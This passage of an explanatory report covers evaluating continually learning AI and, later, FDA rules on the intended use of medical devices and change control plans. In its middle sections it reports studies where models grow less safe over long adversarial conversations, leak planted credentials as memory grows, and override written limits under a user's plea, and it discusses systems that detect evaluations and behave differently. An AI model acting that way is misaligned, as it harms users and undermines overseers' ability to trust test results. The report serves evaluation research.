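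Existing forecasters solve easier problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues, who predicted how a model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates within one conversation. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models that read one reasoning run and forecast whether the system would answer consistently if run again and whether changing the input would change its answer. These models outperformed simpler methods, but the system they forecast did not learn between runs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) is closer in subject, describing 400 simulated cases for testing whether evaluators can predict loss of control, including 100 in which agents change for the worse on their own. The cases specify in advance which tool calls, file changes and log entries count as evidence.

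### Small differences can grow

A monitor can only work if similar states and similar experiences lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system they don't, because small differences grow exponentially:

d(n) = d₀ e^(λn)

Here d₀ is the difference between two copies at the start, d(n) is the difference after n sessions, and λ is the growth rate, known as a Lyapunov exponent. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.1 per session and that evaluators can measure the starting state to within 0.001. An error of that size grows to 0.1 when e^(0.1n) = 100, which takes about 46 sessions. If 0.1 is the largest error they can accept, they cannot usefully forecast beyond that point. Measuring the start ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 23 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same problem, even though they have a good understanding of the equations that govern the atmosphere.

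Nobody appears to have measured λ for a continually learning product. *Chaos in reason* (2026) describes a related experiment on reasoning within a single answer. A tiny disturbance to a model's internal state had no visible effect at first, because the disturbed and undisturbed runs chose identical tokens. Then one token differed, and the runs diverged quickly. The experiment gives qualitative evidence of sensitivity but did not yield a reliable overall growth rate.

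Other evidence suggests that differences can stay bounded. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three open models departed from GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for keeping to the original goal. If Dₜ is the KL divergence at turn t, they fitted

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + bDₜ

When b is negative, divergence tends to move toward −a/b, whether it starts above or below that level. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers estimated the level at 20.4 without reminders of the goal and 17.6 with them. The conversations lasted only about eight to ten turns, and random fluctuations alone can produce a negative b in a series this short. The study is better evidence that reminders help than that divergence would stay bounded for months.

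### A system may have several stable end states

Even a quite predictable system can surprise its evaluators, because it may settle into one of several stable patterns, called attractors, depending on what it experiences. The service agent might become strict about refunds after dealing with most customers, but lax after dealing with customers who complain persistently. Test runs that begin with ordinary customers might never reveal the lax pattern.

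Suppose again that evaluators complete 300 independent runs and none ends badly. If the true rate of bad outcomes is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, about 100 of 10,000 customers' copies would turn out badly. The evaluators would need about 3,000 runs with no bad outcome to lower the upper limit to 0.1 per cent.

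The calculation covers only the conditions that the evaluators sampled. If no simulated customer ever came back after a refund, 3,000 clean runs would provide no evidence about customers who do. No number of good runs can rule out a harmful end state, although a single bad run is enough to prove that one exists. Attackers make this worse because they choose the unusual inputs that evaluators are least likely to have sampled.

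Language models show stable end states, at least in conversation. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. Each model's final replies fell in a region of their own whatever the topic, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds. When different models debated each other, some pulled their partners towards their own style. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90 per cent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude to a "spiritual bliss" state of symbolic messages.

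These debates measured style and opinion, not safety, but they suggest that a model's end state depends partly on its conversation partner. A sandbox with only one kind of simulated customer could therefore miss end states that other kinds might produce.

### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that nobody will know how serious these obstacles are without measuring them. They want evaluators to start with existing systems, such as chatbots with memory, and they want developers to use the results to choose learning mechanisms that evaluators can test.

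One proposal is to use update rules that make differences between copies shrink. If each session multiplied a difference by 0.9, a difference of 0.1 would fall to 0.01 after about 22 sessions, and an error in measuring the starting state would matter less and less. But the effects of old experiences may fade in the same way, so the system could lose lessons the customer wants it to keep.

Gated learning would stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. With the illustrative growth rate above, a developer might reset or retest each copy after 40 sessions. Kaplanski's experiment gives some support for limiting memory. After a disturbance of about 400 tokens, the loop ended outside its original group of texts in about 36 per cent of runs when the model kept only recent text, and in about half when it kept everything. With full memory and a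 disturbance of 1,500 tokens, the share was 75 to 80 per cent.

An automatic pause, or circuit-breaker, would stop learning or restore an earlier state when the monitor could no longer forecast reliably. This works only if the monitor detects the problem in time, and an abrupt change in behaviour would leave little time to respond.

Developers can also change what drives an agent to explore. Rewarding curiosity exposes more of the agent's possible behaviour but makes it more sensitive to small differences. An agent rewarded for avoiding surprises is steadier, but it may settle into a pattern that is hard to leave. All these measures would be voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect only some developers to adopt them.

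### Safety over long conversations

How a system changes over time is easiest to test in conversations, because every chatbot already adapts within a session. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B with one harmful request about specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and an automated classifier judged every reply. For each model and request, they ran 2,500 conversations with about 51 assistant replies each.

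The first replies were safe 85 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and request. By the sixth reply the range was 38 to 61 per cent, and by the last it was 15 to 44 per cent. In all six combinations of model and request, most of the decline came within the first six replies. A six-reply test would therefore detect most of the decline but still overestimate how safe the assistant is later.

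The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, but the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation affects the replies as well as the latest message, although a harmless-looking message can still serve a harmful aim. The experiment shows that such a decline can happen, but it used only two requests and one automated judge, so it can't establish how common the decline is.

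Related tests cover more situations but use shorter conversations. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that three assistants gave more harmful answers when simulated users spread a harmful aim over several turns than when they stated it at once. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests 26 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are much closer to current products. Its multi-turn part uses 229 conversations of two to five turns in which the first violation occurs after the first turn.

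### Safety as memory accumulates

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest existing experiment to the proposed sandbox, reported in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They tested office assistants with eight memory designs on about 4,000 simulated interactions at a medical practice and about 4,000 at a university registrar. They also used real mailboxes from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. After every 200 interactions, they gave each assistant the same 40 requests, using a read-only copy of its memory so that the tests would not alter the original.

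The researchers also sent each request to the same model without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content came from something the assistant had stored. They needed this comparison because violations can increase over time for reasons other than memory. In one Enron mailbox, violations accumulated even for an assistant with no memory, as the emails became more sensitive in the period before the company's collapse.

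The violation rate usually rose as memory filled. In the simulated workplaces, it reached roughly 30 to 50 per cent for designs that search widely through old material, but stayed mostly between 10 and 20 per cent for a design that favours recent material. Nobody attacked the assistants, and many errors resembled ordinary office mistakes. One assistant summarised two employees' severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 as a range, and later promised a third employee £20,000.

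These rates overstate the everyday risk. The researchers chose requests that had made at least one design fail in a pilot, and their automated judge was too strict. When a person checked 855 pairs of answers, only 81 of the 161 violations the judge attributed to memory were real, though the judge had missed none. The researchers argue that such errors would raise every measurement equally and so could not create the upward trend. That is plausible for most of the errors, but the judge sometimes mistook a person's own records for someone else's, and a fuller memory could produce more of those mistakes.

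A second test does not use the judge. The researchers planted unique fake credentials in the files of agents that help software developers, then checked whether the credentials appeared in replies, files or logs. Across 20 tasks, leaks became more common in all seven combinations of model and software as memory grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10 per cent (two leaks) on one platform and 30 per cent (six leaks) on another.

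Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts from the retrieved notes whether the next answer will be a violation. It caught 97 per cent of violations at the medical practice and 98 per cent at the registrar. Judging from its combined scores for accuracy and coverage, only about half of its warnings were correct at the practice and about four in ten at the registrar. A company could use the monitor to send doubtful answers for checking, but it does not predict how an agent will behave weeks later.

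Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, tested nine models over three rounds, starting from memories that already contained misleading entries. When the models only stored their own answers, their average unsafe rate on questions about subjects such as health and finance was 76 per cent in the first round and 75 per cent in the third. When simulated users praised risky answers and criticised cautious ones, the rate rose from 76 to 86 per cent over the three rounds.

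The results for tasks with software tools are harder to interpret. Even without biased feedback, the average unsafe rate rose from 76 to 84 per cent over the three rounds. But two models were also tested on these tasks without memory, and the unsafe rate of one of them, Qwen3-32B, still rose from 78 to 89 per cent. Much of the increase may therefore come from harder tasks in later rounds. Evaluators can avoid this problem by repeating the same tests at each pause, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

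The table compares four of these studies with the proposal.

| Study | What accumulates | Length of a run | Do inputs react to the system? | Same tests with learning paused? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | Conversation | About 8–10 turns | In one of two settings | No | Level at which drift settles |
| Salmani and Lewis | Conversation | About 51 replies | Yes | No | None |
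| Xie and colleagues | Stored memories | 3 rounds | Only the feedback | No | None |
| Al-Tawaha and colleagues | Stored memories | About 4,000 interactions | No | Yes | Whether the next answer is unsafe |

None of them includes both a long history and users who react, and none updates the model's weights. A developer whose product learns by updating its weights would have to build most of the sandbox without a tested example to follow.

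### The cost and realism of simulated memory

Nobody can test every possible history. Salmani and Lewis tried searching every conversation in which the assistant and the user each had two possible messages at every turn. With 11 messages, there were 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations, about as many as they could practically search. There would be about 2.5 × 10³⁰ with 101 messages.

Even a sample of histories can require a lot of testing. If evaluators paused a history of 4,000 interactions after every 200 to run 40 tests, they would collect 800 test answers over 20 pauses. For 300 such histories, they would need 1.2 million interactions and 240,000 test answers to examine one memory design in one kind of workplace. They can run separate histories at the same time, but the interactions within each history have to run in order. They can also save computing by copying the memory at each pause, because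 replaying a history from the start for each of the 20 pauses would take 42,000 interactions instead of 4,000.

Budgets already limit what researchers test. Ko and Geiping, for example, ran Claude Opus 4.5 for 10 turns instead of 20 because of the cost. The most capable models are likely to be the most expensive to test this way, although their behaviour after months of learning may matter most.

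A simulation is of little use if it is unrealistic, but the simulated memories do not have to reproduce every sequence of events. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions completely, violations still generally rose with the amount of memory, though one design that organises memories in a tree did much better after the shuffle. For many designs, the content of the memory seems to matter more than its order. This may not apply to weight updates, which build directly on one another.

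The choice of test material also matters, as violation rates were lower in the real Enron mailboxes than in the simulated workplaces. Recorded emails are more natural, but their writers cannot react to the assistant as language models playing users can. Those models may not stay in character, however. Some of the models whose drift Dongre and colleagues measured were playing customers, and they departed from the goals they had been given. Evaluators therefore have to check the simulated customers as well as the agent. *AI Sandboxes* warns against using sandbox results to support claims about deployment beyond the conditions that evaluators modelled and measured.

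### If the system recognises the test

Good sandbox results would be weak evidence of how a system would behave after release if it detected the sandbox and behaved differently there. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes preliminary research in which AI systems sometimes detected an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Most evidence on such strategic behaviour came from theory and laboratory experiments, so the report treats the likelihood of this behaviour in ordinary use as highly uncertain.

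Continual learning could make it easier for a system to recognize a test, because a system with a long memory can compare thousands of interactions. It might detect that every customer writes in the same style, or that the same 40 requests keep recurring. Pausing learning during the tests prevents the system from remembering those requests, but it can still detect cues from the simulated customers. A system that chooses its own tasks could also avoid experiences that would reveal how it might change.

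Evaluators can make the sandbox harder for the system to recognise by mixing real messages into the simulated ones and wording tests like ordinary requests. They can then compare sandbox copies with the first copies in public use. If sandbox and public copies with similar histories refuse requests at clearly different rates, the sandbox results are a poor guide to behaviour after release, whether the cause is strategic behaviour or an unrealistic simulation.

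### Are there simpler alternatives?

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the objection that, instead of following their proposal, evaluators should run a full set of tests after every learning step, as in traditional online learning. They reply that this is impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. The reply is convincing for personal assistants but less so for a product with one shared model. Cursor, for example, already tests each new version of Composer before releasing it, though such tests cannot show how the model will change next.

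Another objection is that companies already explore a model's possible behaviour by fine-tuning it or attacking it before release. This is partly right, since a sandbox is in many ways a longer version of this. The proposal adds experience like that of actual customers, and forecasts for individual copies.

Filters on a system's outputs can stop plainly harmful answers, but developers tune them to the version they release. A system that keeps learning after release may develop a new kind of failure that its filters miss or catch too late.

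It may also be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system that avoids both chaos and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility and say only experiments can settle it. A related objection is that users already build kinds of agents that no evaluator foresaw, so nobody can test them all in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that evaluators need to study what different agent designs can do with the same model, and that trajectory testing can be part of that work.

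## Stating what the system is for when its uses keep changing

No evaluator can test a learning system on every history it might have, so someone has to decide which histories and failures matter. For a medical device, that decision starts with the maker's statement of what the product is for.

Suppose a company sells software that examines photographs of moles and scores each mole for the risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Its stated purpose is to help dermatologists in specialist clinics decide whether to biopsy a mole on an adult patient. The tool and its figures are invented.

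### What a stated purpose settles

Each part of the mole tool's purpose determines some of the evidence the company needs. Because the users are dermatologists, a trial has to test whether dermatologists make better decisions with the score than without it. The patients in the trial have to be adults at specialist clinics. The score informs a decision about biopsy, so the natural comparison is with the laboratory's finding on the tissue. If the company sold the same software to the public, it would need different evidence, such as whether a low score leads people to put off seeing a doctor.

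*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (Murali, Thakor and colleagues, 2026) advises makers of tests for drug-resistant infections to specify the sample, users, setting, output and clinical action before choosing their evidence. Good results for one purpose do not show that a test works for another. A test may correctly find a resistance gene in a bacterium without establishing that the bacterium will survive the drug, because the gene may not be active. A test that predicts whether a drug will work needs a separate count of the cases in which it wrongly predicts success. A system that tracks resistance across a population needs evidence that its samples are representative.

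The purpose also determines whether the regulator has a role. In the United States, software is generally a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes by risk. For many low- and moderate-risk devices, it then compares a new product's intended use and technology with those of a product already on the market. The FDA can't reliably classify a product or make this comparison without knowing what the product is for.

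### The American and European definitions

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) defines intended use as the general purpose of a product or its function. Intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. A disclaimer that a product is not for medical use is therefore relevant but not necessarily decisive.

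Indications for use are more specific. They describe the disease or condition that a device diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. The mole tool's intended use is to help specialists decide whether to do a biopsy, and its indication is suspected melanoma in adults. One intended use can cover several indications, so a company can sometimes add an indication without changing the intended use.

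The EU's AI Act defines intended purpose as the use for which the provider intends a system, including the specific context and conditions. The provider specifies these in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of both. For example, the mole tool's maker would have to consider that a busy clinic might use it on a fifteen-year-old even though the instructions say it is for adults.

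Both definitions begin with what the maker intends rather than what the system can do. The maker of a frozen product can examine its abilities at release and consider how people might misuse them. But when a system adapts after release, some misuse becomes possible only after months of learning, and it is unclear how much of that a maker could reasonably foresee.

### How learning can outgrow the purpose

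Solaiman (2025) notes in *From Bench to Bedside* that medical device rules have typically covered locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an unlocked model, so there is little direct experience of how such a device would drift from its purpose.

A system that learns one task can become able to do others. The FDA gives the example of a model trained to identify tumours in biopsy images, which could work on several types of tissue and image. The mole tool might become good at recognising skin infections as it learns from more photographs. Its approved purpose would not change, but clinicians would have a new reason to use it outside that purpose.

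Copies of a system can also become different products if each learns from local results. A copy at a cancer centre receives many photographs of melanomas, while one at a small clinic receives mostly photographs of harmless moles. The two may then give the same photograph different scores, and the original trial results may not be accurate for either copy. In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a webinar for device makers, officials asked companies to state whether a planned change would apply to every copy or only locally.

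If the system learns from conversation, its users influence what it becomes good at. Suppose the mole tool has a chat function and dermatologists keep asking it about treatment. If it learns from the answers they accept, it will get better at recommending treatments, although the company never set out to sell a treatment adviser. American law counts design as evidence of intent, and the company designed the tool to learn from whatever its users asked. An argument that this use was accidental therefore looks weak to me, although no court has yet rejected it.

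A general-purpose model has no single purpose to begin with. FDA notes that the developers of such models generally don't intend them as medical devices. Another company may build a device on one, often with little information about how the developer trained it. Later changes to the model could then affect the device's intended use without any decision by the device maker. *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* considers the same difficulty under EU device law and discusses how a provider can support safety claims about a general-purpose model it has fine-tuned for one medical task.

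### One tool and three updates

The mole tool starts with a sensitivity of 90 per cent, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 melanomas, and a specificity of 80 per cent, meaning it clears 80 of every 100 harmless moles. It then goes through three updates.

| Update | What changes | What stays the same | Has the purpose changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Sensitivity rises to 93% | Users, patients, output and decision | No |
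| New patient group | The tool also scores moles on teenagers | Users, output and decision | Disputed |
| New kind of advice | The tool recommends treatments | Users and patients | Yes |

The first update comes from training the tool on the clinics' biopsy results. FDA officials gave this kind of change, in which retraining on new data from the same population and the same type of input improves performance, as an example of what a maker may plan in advance. Such an update can stay within the approved purpose and still make the tool worse for some of the patients it is meant for. Suppose that one melanoma patient in ten has dark skin. If sensitivity falls from 81 to 75 per cent for those patients and rises from 91 to 95 per cent for the others, overall sensitivity still rises from 90 to 93 per cent.

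The second update happens because some clinics also treat teenagers and add their photographs. The company could argue that only the indications have changed and the intended use is the same, since the tool still helps dermatologists decide on a biopsy. The opposing argument is that the original evidence provides very little information about teenagers. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 adults examined have melanoma, compared with one in every 1,000 teenagers. Even if the tool were equally accurate in both groups, about a third of the adults it flagged would have melanoma, but only about one in 216 of the teenagers. A score that justifies a biopsy in an adult would lead to many unnecessary biopsies in teenagers.

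In the United States, the maker of a medical device can submit a change plan with the device, and changes that follow the authorised plan need no new application. BioWorld's *Stakeholders seek clarity on intended use, combo products* reported that FDA's 2023 draft guidance on these plans seemed to exclude any new intended use or indication. Makers asked for more flexibility. The final version of December 2024 kept the rule that planned changes should stay within the intended use but, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, softened the position on indications. A plan may now include some changes to indications, such as use with an additional compatible device.

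The exceptions so far are modest. Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, said the agency had authorised at least a handful, including one type that added a human genetic variant, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. She also said some companies "shoot for the moon" and try to use a plan to change the intended use itself.

FDA also lets a plan cover a subgroup of the originally authorised population if the maker later retrains the device on more data from that subgroup. The mole tool's maker could use this route for adults with dark skin, but not for teenagers, who were never in the authorised population. A separate FDA draft covering all devices, which JD Supra summarised in 2024, gave changes that require new clinical data as an example of major changes generally unsuitable for a plan. Melanoma is much rarer in teenagers than in adults, so new clinical data would be hard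 to avoid. I would therefore treat the second update as needing a new application, even if the company is right that the intended use has not changed.

The third update changes the tool's purpose under any interpretation. After learning from the dermatologists' notes, the tool starts adding treatment recommendations to its scores. Biopsy results can confirm a score, but only patients' later health can show whether a treatment was right. The purpose changes when the tool first gives such recommendations, whether or not the company has edited its label.

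In a continually learning product, these changes might happen together instead of in separate updates. One month of cases from a single clinic could improve the tool's accuracy, extend its use to teenagers and teach it about treatment. The company would have to check for each change, because an overall accuracy figure would show only the first.

### Medical advice from models with no medical purpose

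Even a frozen general-purpose model can give advice that would normally require approval. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They instructed each model to act as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office. They also told it that the FDA had not authorised it as a device, so it could support a clinician's judgement but not give specific directives, especially in an emergency.

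The researchers first asked for advice on preventive care. They then described one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they wrote as a desperate intern who did not know what to do. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, then repeated the procedure with 48 examples from FDA guidance added to the instructions. The table shows how often the models nevertheless gave device-like advice, meaning a specific diagnosis or treatment.

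| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final answer | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Desperate intern, short instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Desperate intern, 48 examples added | 68% | 76% |

Adding the examples did not change the overall rates in emergencies, and with the intern's plea Llama-3 broke the rules about twice as often. In a few preventive-care runs with the short instructions, Llama-3 also began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal.

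Each emergency figure is based on only 25 responses, and newer models may follow such instructions better. The researchers also counted advice as device-like regardless of the developer's intent, so their results do not establish that OpenAI or Meta was marketing an unapproved device. But the results are good evidence that a written instruction did not reliably keep these models to a stated purpose.

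Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. This is hard to reconcile with their own examples, in which Llama-3 recommended aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

Neither model learned from its users, whose approval could have weakened the instructions further.

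### What FDA's advisers said

FDA put the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers, in November 2024. The agency's briefing paper described how a generative product could exceed its intended use without anyone planning it. An app that summarises a patient's appointment might invent a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned. FDA generally treats an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs as low-risk, but a generative version that began directing patients to a different combination would be performing a new medical function. FDA suggested that makers consider whether generative AI is the right technology for such a product.

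According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee wanted makers to go beyond a general statement of purpose and describe specific use cases, the care setting, the expertise users need, whether a person checks the output and whether the model is locked. The committee thought the right performance measures depended on the intended use, and it recommended automated monitoring of how people use a product after release. This monitoring matters most for an adaptive system, because it could show the system's actual purpose diverging from its stated one.

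The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices it discussed as products intended to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent psychiatric conditions, including some that improve access to professionals. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools, as recorded in FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The discussion therefore covered products sold as AI therapists but mostly excluded general chatbots that people use as therapists, even if both ran on the same model.

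The August 2025 version of FDA's guidance on change plans has a similar limit. It applies to AI devices that makers submit for review, so it does not cover a chatbot whose developer never applies. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a non-profit that studies healthcare safety, put the misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for 2026.

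The dispute has since moved to products that invite health questions. In a May opinion piece, Martin and Peile (2026) argued that ChatGPT Health is a medical device because its intended use includes referral and diagnosis from symptoms, and called on FDA to intervene. Their argument relies on the existing definition of intended use. It would be harder to make about a general assistant that began giving the same advice only because its users kept asking for it.

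### Confining the system or replacing the purpose

The most direct response is to confine learning to the stated purpose. The mole tool's maker could require the patient's age, reject photographs of teenagers and let updates change only the score. FDA similarly suggests that makers set boundaries on what automatic updates may change. Such limits work well when the inputs and outputs are narrow. They are much harder to set for a system that answers in free text, because limits strict enough to stop unapproved advice also block useful help. In the emergency scenarios, some of the rule-breaking advice was to give naloxone for an opioid overdose, which is what a trained bystander should do.

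Regulators could instead approve a system for its abilities or its level of risk. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators could authorise "generalized" decision support without tying it to particular indications, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how best to assess such a broad product. Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, proposes concentrating surveillance on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm. But risk depends on how a system is used. The mole tool was equally accurate in adults and teenagers, yet its warnings meant very different things in the two groups. An assessor estimating risk has to assume particular users and patients, which amounts to stating a purpose. Risk is more useful for deciding how closely to monitor a product than for deciding what evidence its approval needs.

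A third possibility is to approve the maker's process, so that a company with a good record of testing and correcting its products could release updates without a separate review of each one. Weissman and colleagues note that this "firm-based" approach would suit language models but offers uncertain guarantees of safety and effectiveness. Cursor's monitoring caught the bad habits Composer had learned, but a fall in the rate of edits shows up quickly, whereas a missed melanoma may not be discovered for months or years. By then, a medical company with an equally careful process could have released many more updates.

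Licensing, which would treat a system somewhat like a doctor, fits a general assistant better than a list of indications does. A medical licence covers a broad field, and a doctor earns it through examinations and supervised practice. An AI system could likewise start with a limited scope, work under supervision and take on more as evidence accumulated, and it would be re-examined regularly. The simulated histories that Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could form part of the training period.

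The main objection is that a doctor's licence belongs to one person, whereas an AI product may have thousands of copies that learn separately, so examining one copy gives weak evidence about the others. A doctor who loses a licence stops practising, but if an AI product lost one, regulators would have to decide whether to withdraw one hospital's copy or every copy, and whether the company or the hospital should answer for what the AI had learned.

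Confinement is the better choice for a narrow product such as the mole tool, because the product loses little usefulness and the original evidence stays relevant. A general assistant would lose too much usefulness if confined, so licensing suits it better in principle, but only if examiners can show that a result from one copy still holds for the others after they have learned from different users.

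## Getting approval for future changes to a medical device in the United States

The mole tool's maker will want to improve it as more biopsy results come in, even if the tool is limited to biopsy decisions in adults. American device rules can slow this down. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged while in use. Before selling a version with changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker generally has to file a new application and wait for a decision.

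Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo requests are for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires clinical evidence. In *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) counted 53,315 supplementary applications for 1,678 devices of all kinds with premarket approval, or about 32 per device, although the paper gives the average as 3,177. They also note that approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. A company that retrained its model every month and waited a year for each approval would always be selling a version that was a year out of date.

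### From a discussion paper to a law

FDA's answer was the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which a maker can submit with its device. FDA introduced the idea in a 2019 discussion paper on AI software and began authorising plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Congress gave the practice an explicit legal basis in 2022, when it added section 515C to the main American law on food, drugs and devices. The section lets FDA approve or clear a plan for future changes along with the device. A change that follows the plan then needs no further application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The section applies to all devices, with or without software.

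In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the British medicines and devices regulator published five principles for plans that cover future changes to machine-learning devices. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. Keeping the plan bounded is hardest when the system learns continually, because the maker has to specify in advance how the system may change.

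The FDA published its detailed advice on AI devices as a draft in April 2023 and finalized it in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, considers the new title the most noteworthy difference, since it covers all AI and not only machine learning. The final version also added advice on version numbers, what to tell users, and which types of application can establish or amend a plan.

FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. Its page for the new version lists no differences and describes the same three-part plan for the same three routes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the new version and includes the same flowchart and worked examples as in December. Neither source gives a clear sign of a change in policy, but a maker with an older draft plan should compare the two texts. Neither version is legally binding, unlike section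 515C. Separate guidance on plans for all types of device was still a draft when Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* listed it among FDA's priorities to finalise in 2026.

### What a plan contains

FDA officials explained the three parts in FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for device makers. The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change. The changes should be few, specific, and testable by the maker, and each should be one that would otherwise need a new application. The mole tool's maker might list retraining on new photographs and biopsy results from adults at specialist clinics, and accepting photographs from a second make of camera.

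The second part is the modification protocol, which explains how the maker will carry out and test each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the procedure for releasing the update. For the first change, the mole tool's maker could promise to keep test photographs separate from training photographs and to release the new version only if it meets these criteria:

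- sensitivity of at least 90 per cent and specificity of at least 80 per cent
- no loss of sensitivity in patients with dark skin

The maker has to set such criteria before it sees the results, so it can't choose the test that makes the new version look best. The FDA recommends a table that links every planned change to the methods for making and testing it.

The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. The maker has to compare a version containing each change with the original device, then consider how the changes affect one another and the rest of the product. For example, the mole tool might pass its tests with either change alone, the retraining or the new camera. But if most of the retraining photographs came from the old camera, retraining could make the tool worse with the new one.

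FDA also recommends that makers tell users about the plan on the device's label and update the label after each change with the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how they implemented it. Otherwise, a dermatologist might rely on published accuracy figures for a version that the clinic no longer uses.

Plans are optional. If FDA and the maker cannot agree on one, FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. An authorised plan applies to a particular version of the device, so a maker that makes a significant change the plan does not cover must resubmit the plan with its new application.

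Because FDA does not review versions changed under the plan, a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance by comparison with the device must use the version FDA originally authorised. A changed version can be used for comparison only after it has gone through a new 510(k).

### Who makes a change, and which copies receive it

The description of modifications has to state whether each update is manual or automatic, and whether it is global (the same for every copy) or local (dependent on the clinic or the patient). The table applies these choices to the mole tool.

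| | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Engineers retrain the model twice a year and send one new version to every clinic | Engineers adjust a version for each hospital |
| Automatic | A central program retrains the model and releases a version that passes its tests | Each clinic's copy retrains itself on that clinic's biopsy results |

Nicholas Petrick, an FDA official, confirmed in the webinar that the guidance covers devices whose models change automatically, which he called continuously learning or adaptive AI. His colleague MiRa Jacobs said automatic changes add complexity. FDA strongly encourages makers to discuss these changes with the agency before applying.

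When updates are automatic, nobody is there to notice if a new version passed its tests for a bad reason. Local updates make the clinics' copies of the device diverge. A continually learning device that adapts to each clinic has both problems.

### Deciding whether a change needs an application

When a maker has a change ready, it first checks whether the description of modifications includes that change. It then checks whether it followed the protocol's methods and whether the new version met the performance criteria. If the change passes all three checks, the maker can release the new version and keep a record of the change and its analysis.

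If the change fails either check, the maker has to assess it under the ordinary rules. The change will usually need an application, because plans contain only changes significant enough to need one. A planned change that misses its criteria is not covered by the plan, even if the maker thinks the shortfall is harmless.

FDA has given several hypothetical examples. The first two in the table come from a report by Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, and the third from the webinar.

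| Device | Change a plan could cover | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining reduces false alarms without reducing sensitivity | The alarm starts predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that helps primary care doctors assess skin lesions | It works with additional types of camera | Patients use it themselves |
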